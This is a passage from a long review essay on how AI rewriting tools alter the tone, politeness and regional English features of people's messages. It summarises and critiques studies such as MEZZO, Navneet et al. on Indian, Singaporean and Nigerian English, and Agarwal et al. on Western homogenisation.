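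| | Qwen3-14B, "polish" | Llama-3.1-8B, "polish" | Qwen3-14B, "more professional" | Llama-3.1-8B, "more professional" | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words changed | 10% | 36% | 29% | 63% | 21% |
| Toxicity retained | 94% | 42% | 60% | 28% | 92% |
| Politeness retained | 97% | 67% | 81% | 42% | 89% |
| Emotional intensity retained | 98% | 93% | 94% | 80% | 93% |
| Distress retained | 101% | 86% | 91% | 78% | 98% |
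| Empathy retained | 105% | 95% | 98% | 91% | 100% |
| Irony retained | 101% | 101% | 102% | 88% | 97% |

Figures above 100% mean the reader did slightly better with the polished messages. On toxicity, the other two models kept 76% and 90% when asked to polish, which puts them between Qwen3-14B and Llama.

Across fourteen combinations of model and request, including the translation control, retention of toxicity fell by 9.7 percentage points and retention of politeness by 7.8 for every 10% of words changed. Retention fell by only 2.5 points for emotional intensity, 2.1 for distress, and less than one for empathy and irony.

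Which words a rewrite changes seems to matter as well as how many. Translating the messages into another language and back changed 21% of the words. On that trend, toxicity retention should have fallen by about 20 points, but it fell by only 8. Llama's polishing lowered it by 58 points, instead of the expected 35 or so. The comparison is rough because the percentages of words changed are averages over all the signals.

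Llama tended to delete the words and punctuation that people use to show anger. It removed profanity from 82% of the messages that contained any, repeated punctuation from 84%, and intensifiers from 65%, while Qwen3-14B removed profanity from only 26%. Style guides treat these features as clutter, but Llama's rewrites removed more than clutter, because they made the writer's attitude harder to read. They reduced the variation in the reader's estimates that matched people's toxicity ratings by 95%, but the unrelated variation by only 11%. Retention is higher than those figures might suggest because it depends on the order of the messages, which can partly survive even when the gaps between them have almost vanished.

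### How two different comments came to sound alike

For example, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, people had rated one comment 0.17, which is mildly dismissive, and another 0.89, which is openly hostile. The software reader scored the originals 0.33 and 0.93, so they were still easy to tell apart.

Llama then polished both comments. It changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs", which removed the insult and the claim that a drunk person will be to blame. The reader scored the polished version of the dismissive comment 0.04 and that of the hostile one 0.01. The gap had shrunk from 0.60 to 0.03, and the hostile writer now seemed slightly milder than the dismissive one.

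Had polishing lowered both scores by the same amount, the reader could still have told which writer was more hostile. Instead, it lowered the hostile comment's score much further. Chen and Chen compare this to dynamic range compression in audio, which turns down the loud parts of a recording so that they are closer to the quiet parts. To measure it, they sorted the messages into ten groups by their human ratings, then plotted the reader's average estimate after polishing against the average before. They summarised each curve with two straight lines that meet at a bend:

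h ≈ a + β₋ · min(g − τ, 0) + β₊ · max(g − τ, 0)

Here g is the estimate from the original messages, h is the estimate from the polished ones, τ is the position of the bend, and a is the height of the curve there. The slopes below and above the bend are β₋ and β₊. A slope of 1 preserves the differences between messages, and a slope of 0 erases them.

For toxicity, Llama's slope was 0.59 below the bend and 0.06 above it. Polishing would therefore shrink a 1-point gap between the reader's estimates for two mild comments to about 0.59 points, and the same gap between two hostile comments to only 0.06. Toxicity fell by 1.88 standard deviations in the most toxic fifth of comments and by 0.16 in the least toxic fifth.

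Politeness followed a similar pattern. Polishing made the rudest fifth of requests seem 0.70 standard deviations more polite, and the politest fifth 0.22. Distress did not follow this pattern. Llama made writers seem more distressed at every level, by 0.61 standard deviations among the calmest fifth and 0.27 among the most distressed. Readers of polished messages might therefore worry about people who are fine and find it harder to tell who is distressed.

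### Can readers learn to allow for polishing?

People who receive many polished messages might learn to read them differently, as the colleagues of a very reserved person learn that "slightly disappointed" means furious. This can work only if angrier writers still sound angrier after polishing. Suppose three writers have hostility levels of 5, 7 and 9. If polishing makes them sound like 2, 4 and 6, which Chen and Chen call a shift, an experienced reader can add 3 each time. If all three sound like 2, which they call a collapse, experience can't help because nothing in the text distinguishes them.

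To separate the two, Chen and Chen retrained the software reader on polished messages and tested it on new ones. Its correlation with the toxicity ratings rose from 0.345 to 0.533, recovering 39% of the drop from the original 0.830. For politeness, retraining recovered 54%. They attribute the rest to collapse, but that is probably an overestimate. They retrained a reader of the same size on at most 4,000 messages per signal, and a more capable reader trained on more examples might detect clues that this one missed.

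They also had a general-purpose language model, with no special training for the task, rate the messages with and without being told that an AI had polished them and that it should judge what the original writer felt. Telling it this closed only 6% of the gap for toxicity. A label such as "written with AI" would therefore do little to help a reader like this one recover the writer's attitude, though it might make a human reader cautious enough to ask the writer.

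### What the test says about anger and urgency

The table shows that anger survived much better than hostility. The emotional intensity ratings measured how strongly tweet writers felt a particular emotion, such as anger, and even Llama's polishing kept 93% of that signal. This may be because writers often name their feelings or describe what caused them, and polishing is less likely to remove "I'm furious that they cancelled again" than an insult.

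Nobody tested whether rewrites preserve urgency. Chen and Chen warn that readers could lose signals of it, but it wasn't among their six signals, and it doesn't depend on the same wording as those do. A calm sentence such as "The pipe has burst and water is coming through the ceiling" is still urgent. In the project manager's message about the figures, the urgency came from the deadline and the missed filing, so whether it survives depends on whether the rewrite keeps those facts.

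The strongest results also come from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 2024. All four models are small, and Chen and Chen did not test the commercial assistants built into email programs. They say they have no evidence that those assistants remove less. The messages were all in English, and the models polished each one without the conversation around it. Most importantly, no people read the polished versions. A colleague who knows that the sender usually signs off with a joke might notice its absence, which software that processes one message at a time can't do.

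The results for the "more professional" request are more worrying for office workers, because several products offer a button with almost that name. Even Qwen3-14B, which kept 94% of the toxicity signal when asked to polish, kept only 60% when asked to make the text sound more professional. Asking a model to preserve the writer's tone helped only sometimes.

A very different experiment also found that strong feelings fade most. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed social media posts about a career change through chains of 100 AI relays, each told to share the important parts with the next. An AI judge rated how emotional the posts were on a seven-point scale. The most emotional post fell from 6.75 to 3.65. The second most emotional fell from 5.05 to 1.50, and ended up calmer than a post that had started at 3.16. In another set of posts, 94% of the angry ones still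 sounded mainly angry at the end, but only 4% of the disgusted ones still sounded disgusted, and 61% had come to sound hopeful. These models were summarising as well as rewording, and did so 100 times, so a single tone rewrite should do much less damage. But the result supports the distinction in MEZZO, because it suggests a reader may still be able to tell that someone is angry but not how angry.

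### Workplace emails in one style

Office emails contain fewer insults than online comments, but they vary widely in warmth and formality. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied how language models affect that variety, using a game in which players work in a fictional company's human resources department. In five scenarios, players write emails to solve awkward problems, such as refusing a new engineer a private office without dampening his enthusiasm for the job. Language models also wrote their own emails and rewrote people's drafts.

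Another model rated the emails from 1 to 7 for empathy and formality. Most emails written by models were both formal and empathetic, while people's emails varied much more. When models rewrote people's drafts, they moved them towards the same style, and the drafts furthest from that style changed the most. Two people checked the ratings for only four emails.

Some of the changes affected the message as well as the style. In one scenario, a player had to tell a father with a new baby that he could no longer work from home. In a blunt draft, the player called the company "very rigid" and said it made no exceptions. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's version, the player congratulated him on the birth and wanted "to discuss our upcoming workplace changes". This is much kinder, but an employee might think the policy was still open to discussion.

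In another scenario, a laid-off engineer could return only if he recognised what had gone wrong. One player's draft listed "poor work ethic" among the core issues. GPT-4o's rewrite opened with a hope that the email found him well and an acknowledgement of his time and effort. Nguyen and colleagues' scoring guide for this scenario classes a very soft tone as tactless because it plays down the seriousness of the mistake.

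In the game, rewrites usually helped senders get the decision they wanted. GPT-4o played the recipients and also judged whether each email had succeeded. People's own emails succeeded 23.5% of the time, compared with 54% for those by Kimi K2, the best of the models. A model's rewrite of a person's draft sometimes did better than an email the model wrote alone. In the private office scenario, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded about 40% of the time with their own emails and nearly 100% of the time when they rewrote people's drafts. This advantage was weakest in the laid-off engineer's scenario, though it was larger there under some other AI judges.

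These results show what persuades GPT-4o, which may not be what persuades an employee. Nguyen and colleagues had the simulated engineer add a private note about how he really felt, but they told the judge that "What he actually thinks should matter less," so an email could succeed by getting a polite reply from someone who privately resented it. Models also tended to write longer emails, which AI judges may favour. When the researchers limited models to the lengths people used, Kimi K2's success rate fell to 30%, which was still higher than the rate for people's emails.

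The researchers also asked a Qwen model to make emails as blunt and informal as possible, and it failed until they showed it examples that people had written. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a customer stuck in a company's bureaucracy may need a very strongly worded complaint to get anywhere.

If software handles a complaint, strong wording may matter less than the facts. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had models rewrite American consumers' financial complaints in 36 styles associated with different ages, regions, levels of education and social classes. Three AI systems then decided what remedy each complaint deserved. They responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to changes in relevant facts than to changes in style. Putting complaints into one plain, polite style left GPT-4o-mini about as sensitive to the facts as before.

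Even so, between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time, two versions of the same complaint received different decisions about money. Priest didn't vary how angry the complaints sounded, so the study can't rule out that anger helps. But two AI checkers looking for altered facts flagged changes that could affect the remedy in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. For someone complaining to an automated system, losing a fact in the rewrite is probably a bigger risk than losing the angry tone.

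### Friendly or tough in a negotiation

The best evidence about human recipients comes from a study in which people rewrote their own messages. *AI-based writing assistants for emotional tone* (Hagedorn, Klinger and Sassenberg, 2026) reports three experiments run in the United Kingdom in 2023. In the first two, 1,532 people imagined negotiating with a bicycle repair shop over price, warranty and delivery time. Each wrote a one-sentence message and received advice to make it sound either friendly (to make a good impression) or assertive (to get a better offer). Nearly half chose to revise their message.

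People didn't strongly prefer the friendly advice. In the second experiment, 53% of those advised to be assertive revised their message, compared with 45% of those advised to be friendly. They were more willing to follow advice an AI had adapted to their message than generic advice, but the AI never rewrote messages for them.

In the third experiment, 408 new participants imagined working at the shop. Each rated ten of the messages on nine-point scales, without knowing about the advice. The table shows the average ratings of messages before and after their writers revised them.

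| Advice to the writer | What recipients rated | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound friendly (AI-adapted) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Sound friendly (generic) | Would enjoy working with this customer | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| Sound assertive (AI-adapted) | Would make concessions | 5.20 | 4.71 |
| Sound assertive (generic) | Would make concessions | 5.16 | 4.19 |

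The friendly revisions worked as intended, but the assertive ones backfired. Hagedorn and colleagues had expected assertiveness to win concessions, as anger has in some earlier negotiation experiments. They suggest that anger works when the other side takes it as a sign that the angry person won't accept a bad offer, and fails when it seems inappropriate. The recipients in their study also had no real customer to lose, so they may have had little reason to give way.

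The messages suggest another explanation. One customer first said they were "a bit happy" but would like the same warranty. After the assertive advice, they threatened to go elsewhere unless the shop lowered the price or improved the warranty. This turned a wish into an ultimatum, so a recipient who refused to concede might have been reacting to the threat rather than the tone. People can evidently change the force of a message while adjusting its tone, even when they do the rewriting themselves.

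A friendly revision could also keep the grievance. One customer who had called the shop's offers "almost unacceptable" changed this to "not meeting my expectations" and thanked the shop for its effort, but still complained of being overcharged. The analysis doesn't show whether such messages won better terms, because Hagedorn and colleagues tested the effect on concessions only for the assertive advice.

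### When the writer wants the anger gone

Many people ask for a tone rewrite because they don't want the reader to see how angry they are. Someone who has sworn at a colleague in a draft may be grateful for software that deletes the swearing. That writer wants the loss of hostility seen in MEZZO.

Softening can also help the recipient. *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) reports an October 2022 experiment in which 1,574 Americans each chatted online with someone who disagreed with them about gun regulation. In some pairs, one person received suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. At intervals, the software held back that person's message and offered three alternatives. One restated the partner's view, one acknowledged that view as legitimate, and one was simply more polite. The writer could send any of them, edit the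 text or keep the original.

Writers accepted two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. People whose partners had received at least one rated the conversation's quality 4 percentage points higher than people in chats without the software. Their willingness to respect opponents' views was 2.5 points higher, and about 6 points higher in chats with all four suggestions. The software caused no additional change in opinions on guns. Nearly three months later, the researchers found no remaining benefits.

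Argyle and colleagues also reported that the suggestions changed the tone of messages but not their subject. This is weaker evidence that the meaning survived, because a message can stay on the subject of background checks while sounding much less opposed to them. The suggestions also contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals. Still, the writers saw the new wording next to their own and chose to send it.

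Some designers try to remove the attack but keep the feeling behind it. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat program for couples that suggests a revision when it detects verbal aggression. It draws on Nonviolent Communication, a method that treats anger as a sign of an unmet need and encourages people to state their feelings and requests without blame. For example, "You never think about anyone but yourself" might become "I felt hurt when you didn't call, and I need to know when you'll be late." The revision is less hostile, and the partner learns more from it about what is wrong.

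Chan and colleagues tested three versions with 18 couples. In simulated arguments, the version that offered the most empathetic guidance worked best. In real arguments, a more neutral version worked better because it required less thought from people who were already upset. They also cite earlier research in which people welcomed help finding the right words but strongly opposed software that replied for them.

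Other systems aim to calm both sides of a dispute. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) found that AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than inexperienced human mediators did. But a mediator is openly a third party, while a polished message appears to come entirely from its sender.

### Chosen concealment and unnoticed loss

The same rewrite can be exactly what one writer wanted and a serious failure for another. In this constructed example, a tenant writes to a landlord:

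> This is the THIRD time I've told you the heating is off!!! My baby is sleeping in a coat. Are you even reading these?

An assistant returns:

> I'm following up on the heating issue. I'd appreciate your help in resolving it when convenient.

A tenant who wants to hide their anger may be pleased with the calmer wording. But they probably still want the landlord to know about the baby and the two earlier messages, and to come quickly. A better rewrite would conceal the anger and keep the urgency:

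> This is my third message about the heating, which is still off. My baby is sleeping in a coat. Please send someone today.

A tenant who notices what is missing from the assistant's version and sends it anyway has chosen to conceal it, but one who notices only that the message sounds calmer has lost something without knowing it. The landlord receives the same text in both cases, so nobody can tell which happened by analysing the message and would have to ask the tenant.

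Argyle's participants saw the alternatives beside their own words, and Hagedorn's wrote the revisions themselves, so both groups could notice what they were changing. In MEZZO, the models polished old messages whose writers never saw the results. Its figures therefore measure how much a reader can no longer detect, but not how much of it the writers would have wanted to keep. Even a writer's approval is imperfect evidence of that, because someone checking whether a message sounds polite may not check whether it still sounds urgent.

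Chen and Chen acknowledge that polishing gives senders some privacy, because it makes their emotional state harder to infer. But it can also make hostile senders harder for moderators to find. In a simulation by Chen and Chen, half of all senders polished their messages with Llama, and a moderator used software to look for the most hostile tenth of senders. The software found 73% of the hostile senders who wrote unaided but only 6% of those who polished.

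Whether that is a failure depends on the moderator's job. A moderator keeping abuse off a website may not need to remove a comment that is no longer abusive, but polishing hides the evidence from one trying to identify someone who has been harassing another user. In the simulation, polishing barely affected the software's ability to rank senders by distress, which is some reassurance about people who need help.

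## Whose norms do English rewrites follow?

Language models often delete courtesies when they rewrite text by people who use a variety of English other than American. This is harder to justify than deleting an insult, which often helps the writer. Office workers in Delhi, Singapore and Lagos email each other in English every day, with their own conventions for greeting a superior or asking a favour. Models replace many of these conventions with a formal, largely American style. That style can be more direct, but in some situations it is more cautious than Americans' own writing.

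### Which words disappear

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026), in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, counted what five language models removed from 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles: 601 in Indian English, 261 in Singaporean, 89 in Nigerian, and 539 in American English as a baseline. They listed 108 words and constructions typical of the three non-American varieties. Some are politeness markers, such as "kindly" or the Singaporean particle "lah", which adjusts how assertive a sentence sounds. Others are vocabulary, such as "prepone" (to bring forward), or grammar, such as "discuss about".

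The five models were all small and open, with seven or eight billion parameters. Each rewrote every text in response to three requests. The first was "Make this text more professional & grammatically correct", the second asked only for clarity and grammar, and the third also asked the model to keep regional expressions, which reduced the losses somewhat. The table shows the models' combined results for the "professional" request.

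| Type of marker | Example of a change | Markers in the texts | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected sir" → "Hello" | 198 | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" → "Discuss" | 166 | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Revert back" → "Respond" | 260 | 37.1% |
| All | | 624 | 53.1% |

The losses in grammar are unsurprising, because the request asked for correct grammar and American English doesn't use "about" after "discuss". But "kindly" is grammatical in every variety of English, so if the request led the models to remove it, the word "professional" must have been the reason.

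The study has no equivalent list of American markers. In Chen and Chen's MEZZO test, Llama also weakened signals of politeness in ordinary English messages, so some of this loss may come from a general tendency to remove distinctive wording. Counting how often the same models deleted "y'all" or "touch base" from the American texts would help show whether they treat other varieties worse.

### Why the headline figure is only 10%

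The paper's abstract gives an overall erasure rate of 10.26%, which seems to contradict the table. Navneet and colleagues calculated it from a separate rate for each text:

erasure rate = (markers before − markers after) / markers before

An email that keeps only one of its three markers has a rate of 67%. A text with no markers has no rate, because the formula would divide by zero, and according to the paper, the average excludes such texts. But the paper reports 7,450 results for each request, which is exactly 1,490 texts multiplied by five models. The average therefore appears to include every text, with a rate of zero for those without markers.

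The whole collection had only 624 markers, so at least 866 texts had none. Even if every marker was in a different Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian text, 327 of those 951 texts would still have had none.

A rough calculation supports this explanation. The average rate for the "professional" request was 11.6%. If texts with markers lost 53.1% of them and all other texts counted as zero, about 22% of the collection, or 324 texts, contained a marker. Those texts would have had just under two markers each, which is plausible. So 53% is a better estimate of how often a marker disappears, and the 10% figure is low mostly because few texts contained one.

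The same dilution affects the comparison between models, whose rates ranged from 3.5% for Qwen3-8B to 20.5% for Mistral-7B. Navneet and colleagues suggest that Qwen learned from more varied English, but they didn't test this. Qwen's rewrites were also the least similar to the originals, with an average cosine similarity of 0.59 against 0.86 for Mistral, so keeping more regional expressions doesn't clearly make it the better editor.

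### "Kindly do the needful"

Navneet and colleagues open their paper with a sentence common in Indian offices, "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest." A model turns it into "Please complete the task & respond promptly." They say this keeps the core meaning and erases three cultural markers. But each replacement has a different effect.

"Revert back" means "reply" in Indian English, but an American can take it to mean "go back to how things were". Replacing it with "respond" keeps the meaning for Indian readers and prevents American readers from misunderstanding, though the writer loses a familiar expression.

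Rewriting "do the needful" as "complete the task" changes the force of the request. A writer who uses the first phrase is asking the reader to work out what is necessary and do it, while the second implies one defined job. Suppose a clerk receives an email about a visa application and finds that a form is missing. A clerk told to do the needful should get hold of the form, but one told to complete the task might process the application without it and report that the work is done.

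The hardest case is "kindly", which, according to Navneet and colleagues, expresses respect for rank in Indian English. Changing it to "please" alters the attitude the writer meant to express if a director in Mumbai hears deference in "kindly" and only ordinary courtesy in "please". If the director hears no difference, the writer loses only a sign of where they come from. A client in Chicago may even find "kindly" impatient, as in "Kindly remove your feet from the seat", so "please" could convey the writer's respect better.

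Some other markers are easier to judge. "Respected sir" and "Hello" suggest different relationships to almost any reader. Dropping "about" from "discuss about" doesn't change the request or make it less respectful, though a writer may still want to keep the word to sound like a colleague from the same city.

Asking Indian readers which of the two people is senior would help settle the question for "kindly". Navneet and colleagues acknowledge that no speakers of these varieties judged the rewrites. They relied on existing annotated texts and used a language model to check whether markers had survived. Their counts show that the words disappeared, but their account of what those words meant to readers comes from earlier linguistic research.

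Navneet and colleagues also conclude that cultural voice and meaning are largely independent. They base this on their calculation that raising the erasure rate from 0% to 20% would lower the similarity score only from 0.748 to 0.730. But that score is cosine similarity, which can stay high when the meaning changes.

### When people write with suggestions

Writers can restore a lost courtesy before sending a message, so the effect on real messages also depends on which AI changes they accept. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, studied 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all lifelong residents of their own country. The experiment tested inline suggestions rather than rewrites. As participants typed, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words to continue the sentence, which they could accept by pressing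 Tab or ignore.

Everyone wrote at least 50 words in English on each of four topics: a favourite food, a favourite public figure, a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. Random assignment gave the suggestions to 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans. Both groups finished sooner with help:

| | Average time without AI | Average time with AI | Time saved | Share of text from AI |
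|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian participants | 278 seconds | 180 seconds | 35% | 53% |
| American participants | 232 seconds | 161 seconds | 30% | 42% |

The difference in time saved was not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that Americans gained more efficiency. They base this on a second measure, each person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions that person accepted. By that measure, Indians got less from each suggestion. They accepted more suggestions, and changed at least one in a larger share of tasks, to save a similar amount of time.

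With AI, the average cosine similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. To find out which group's style had shifted toward the other's, the researchers compared people who had AI with people from the other country who didn't. AI brought the Indians closer to the Americans' unaided style by 0.22 standard deviations, and the Americans closer to the Indians' by 0.12. Both effects are small, so this is modest evidence that AI shifted writing more toward Western style than toward Indian style.

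The texts are stronger evidence. GPT-4o always suggested pizza or sushi first as a favourite food, and Christmas first as a festival. One Indian participant writing without AI described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and light earthen lamps. Another, using AI, mentioned lamps and fireworks but ended with "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday.

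The leave request is the closest of the four tasks to a workplace rewrite. Without AI, a simple classifier correctly identified whether an Indian or an American had written the email 82.9% of the time. With AI, its accuracy fell to 60%, only slightly better than the 55% it would have scored by labeling every email "Indian". Corrected grammar probably doesn't explain the drop, since the errors found by a grammar checker fell similarly for both nationalities across the four tasks.

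But both groups were accepting phrases from the same model, whose most common suggestions for this task included "finds you well". If everyone opens with the same sentence, their emails become harder to tell apart, even if neither Indians nor Americans would normally write it. The result therefore doesn't show that Indians had adopted American courtesy.

### Copying the politeness, and then believing it

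In *Exploring How AI-Suggested Politeness Strategies Influence Email Writing and Social Perception*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Zhang (2025) had 52 participants write emails with AI suggestions that used different politeness strategies. Participants tended to use the suggested strategies in their own messages. Non-native English speakers did so more than native speakers, partly because they relied more on the AI.

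After seeing more deferential suggestions, writers also tended to think the two parties were more distant. In Brown and Levinson's formula, a speaker judges the social distance, D, before choosing suitable wording, but in Zhang's experiment the wording seems to have changed that judgement. A non-native speaker who is unsure how formal to be with a new manager might therefore take the assistant's deference as information about the manager, although the assistant may know nothing about them.

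In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) show that AI drafts don't always push writers towards Western styles. Their 175 participants, 86 in Japan and 89 in the United States, wrote to a supervisor in their own language to ask a favour, disagree or refuse a task. Each person wrote one email alone, one with an explicit AI draft, and one with an indirect, apologetic one. The researchers counted apologies, polite request forms and similar wording per 100 words.

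Without AI, Japanese participants used more of this wording than Americans. The explicit draft lowered the Japanese participants' count by 3.70, while the apologetic draft raised it by 0.23. For Americans, the apologetic draft raised the count by 4.90 and the explicit draft lowered it by 0.53. So a draft changed people's style most when it differed from how they usually wrote.

This is partly because, on average, 87% to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft. People mostly sent the draft's style, and the change was largest when that style was furthest from their own. Sakai and colleagues also chose the drafts with the strongest contrast, so everyday drafts would cause smaller changes. Even so, the style that reaches the reader depends mainly on the assistant's default. The Americans' results show that an assistant with Japanese habits could make an American sound unusually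 apologetic.

That default also differs between models. When the researchers generated candidate drafts, GPT-5.5's were less indirect and less apologetic than those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models' drafts scored higher on indirectness and apology when the prompt was in Japanese.

### Is the default really Western directness?

Navneet and colleagues say the changes they found favour "Western directness norms", and "Please complete the task & respond promptly" is direct. Experiments on how models give feedback suggest the opposite.

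Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, asked 156 people in the United States and Britain what they would say to someone who wanted an opinion on a poem, presentation or other performance. Each scenario gave the speaker's true opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and usually a goal of being informative, kind or both. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B answered the same 208 scenarios. Zhao and Hawkins used language models to label the politeness strategies in every reply, then corrected the labels by hand.

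People and models both used more positive politeness, such as compliments, as the performance improved. People also used less negative politeness, such as hedging, because good news needs little softening, but the models kept using it. In a separate multiple-choice task, when the speaker's only goal was to be informative, people often chose "It was bad" for a poor performance, while models sometimes chose a softer verdict.

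All the human writers were in the United States or Britain, so these models were more cautious than the Westerners they are supposed to imitate. Zhao and Hawkins warn that a listener could take hedged praise to mean the work was worse than the speaker thought, though they didn't test this. The models were also composing their own feedback, whereas a rewrite starts from the user's wording and may leave much of it unchanged.

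In *The Cost of Perfect English*, Liu and Zhu (2026) had four models polish 106 essays by upper-intermediate learners of English from mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. The learners had argued for or against a smoking ban or part-time jobs for students. The table shows how often certain features occurred per 1,000 words.

| Feature | Students | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Qwen-2.5-Max |
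|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "we", "you" and "our" | 17.2 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Rhetorical questions | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" | 8.0 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| Boosters, such as "undoubtedly" | 9.3 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 7.4 |

Every model removed most of the words that address or include the reader. Gemini also halved the number of hedges, but GPT-4o kept about as many and DeepSeek added a few. So the essays became more impersonal, but not consistently more assertive. One student wrote "I hate them who smoke at the restaurant." GPT-4o kept the conclusion but removed the "I" and the hatred. It called the danger of second-hand smoke "universally acknowledged", which turned a personal objection into a claim about what everyone accepts.

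The instructions explain at least some of this. Liu and Zhu told the models to meet the standards of "elite American/British academic discourse" and didn't include a neutral request for comparison. They argue that the wording is realistic because students often ask to sound like native speakers, but the experiment can't show what the models would have done by default. American students' essays might have lost just as many uses of "you", since academic editors often discourage the word in anyone's writing.

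Liu and Zhu also report that the essays became more alike, citing a fall in the standard deviation of every feature. For words such as "we", that fall means little, because a feature that almost vanishes can't vary much. GPT-4o's hedges are better evidence, because their average barely changed but their standard deviation fell from 8.6 to 5.8. DeepSeek's boosters, however, varied nearly as much as the students' own.

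Other findings are also mixed. Liu and Zhu cite a 2025 study by Y. Moon in which ChatGPT made second-language students' email requests to university staff much more direct. Grammarly's own example, described earlier, became less direct when a stated need was changed to "I would greatly appreciate". The HR emails that models wrote for Nguyen and colleagues were also mostly formal and empathetic rather than blunt.

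The models often remove signs of rank, such as "Respected sir", and signs of closeness, such as "lah" or an inclusive "we". They often keep or add hedges and general expressions of appreciation, which suit a reader of any rank, so directness alone can't explain the pattern. The result resembles a company writing to a customer it has never met. Americans will recognise the style, but most of them don't write this way to a friend or a close colleague. This is an inference from studies that used different models and tasks. To test it, researchers would have to give one model messages from several cultures and label every courtesy it added or removed.

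The evidence for an American default is clearer in spelling and phrasing than in politeness. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports on classifiers that guess an academic author's language background from an abstract. After AI rewriting, the classifiers recognised as few as 11.3% of the British abstracts in one group of older papers, but a larger share of the American ones than before. This suggests the rewrites made other people's abstracts look American. British writers are Western too, so the default is narrower than "Western" implies.

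Asking for a particular variety of English doesn't always help. *Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) describes ChatGPT producing Nigerian Pidgin, a separate language, when asked for Nigerian English. A manager in Lagos who wanted a letter to the board in standard Nigerian English would get something unsuitable.

### Does the default come from the training data?

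The simplest explanation is that models learn from more American English than any other kind. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked this by searching six large text collections, of the kind used to pretrain models, for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. Where the two varieties differ in spelling, the American form made up 73% (in Wikipedia) to 87% (in a collection of books) of occurrences. Where they differ in vocabulary, it made up 61% to 75%.

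The imbalance continued in 21 public data sets used later in training to teach models to follow instructions and give answers that people like. American forms made up 76% of the matches overall and 81% in the data on preferences and safety. American forms were also easier for ten models to predict than British ones, even when both took the same number of tokens, the units in which a model processes text. When the researchers asked for English without naming a variety, American forms dominated the output. Asking for British English reduced them, but British forms still didn't always outnumber them.

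This is good evidence that the data favour American spelling and vocabulary, though it doesn't prove that the data cause the output. It also gives little evidence about politeness, because an email can contain "colour" and "organise" and still sound brusque to a reader in London. Politeness norms are harder to count than spellings, since the same "please" may sound warm in one office and impatient in another.

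### Who decided what counts as polite?

Researchers who build or test polite software need examples that people have labelled as polite or rude, and those labels reflect the labellers' own norms. For the Stanford Politeness Corpus, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013, *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*) paid online workers to rate more than 10,000 requests. Five people rated each request, and all raters had to live in the United States. The researchers adjusted for differences in how strict the raters were, then averaged the five scores.

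A program that learns from these scores learns what American residents consider polite. If a request contains "kindly", the corpus can show how it sounded to five people in the United States but not how it would sound to a reader in Chennai. Averaging the scores also hides any disagreement among the five. The corpus still influences research. Zhao and Hawkins drew on its list of strategies to label their replies, and their writers and raters were all in the United States or Britain.

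*When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) describes a data set that makes such differences easier to study. It contains the raters' backgrounds and their politeness ratings for 1,372 Enron emails and 2,346 participants' rewrites, with an average of nearly seven raters per email. The paper cites earlier work showing that raters' agreement about politeness depended on whether they were native speakers.

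These data sets could plausibly bias research tools. But none of this work shows that Apple, Google, Microsoft or Grammarly trained an assistant on the Stanford corpus, and modern language models are trained on far more text than its 10,000 requests. The corpus is better evidence of how researchers have defined politeness than of why a "Professional" button rewrites text the way it does.

### Does preference training do it?

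After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it to imitate good answers. They then show it pairs of answers, one better than the other, and adjust it to make the better kind more likely. Zhao and Hawkins suspect that this preference training makes models cautious because it rewards avoiding harm.

Their own experiment gives this idea limited support. When 156 raters in the United States and Britain compared a person's reply with a model's, they chose the model's 66% of the time. Training on such choices would reinforce whatever the raters liked about the models' style. But the preferred and rejected replies didn't differ significantly in their politeness strategies (p = 0.087), so the raters may have liked something other than the hedging.

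Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, examined the training more directly. They used ten open model families whose developers had published a version from each stage, so they could see what every stage changed. They wrote 287 requests in American English and in six other varieties, including British English, African American English and Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. They then measured how far each model's replies matched the user's variety:

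convergence = (difference between the replies) / (difference between the requests)

Both differences concern how often features of the variety appear, compared with the American version. A score of 1 means the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means everyone gets the same kind of English. For British spelling, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.171 before any of the later training, 0.120 after learning from good answers, and 0.058 after preference training. A final stage of reinforcement learning left the score almost unchanged, at 0.060.

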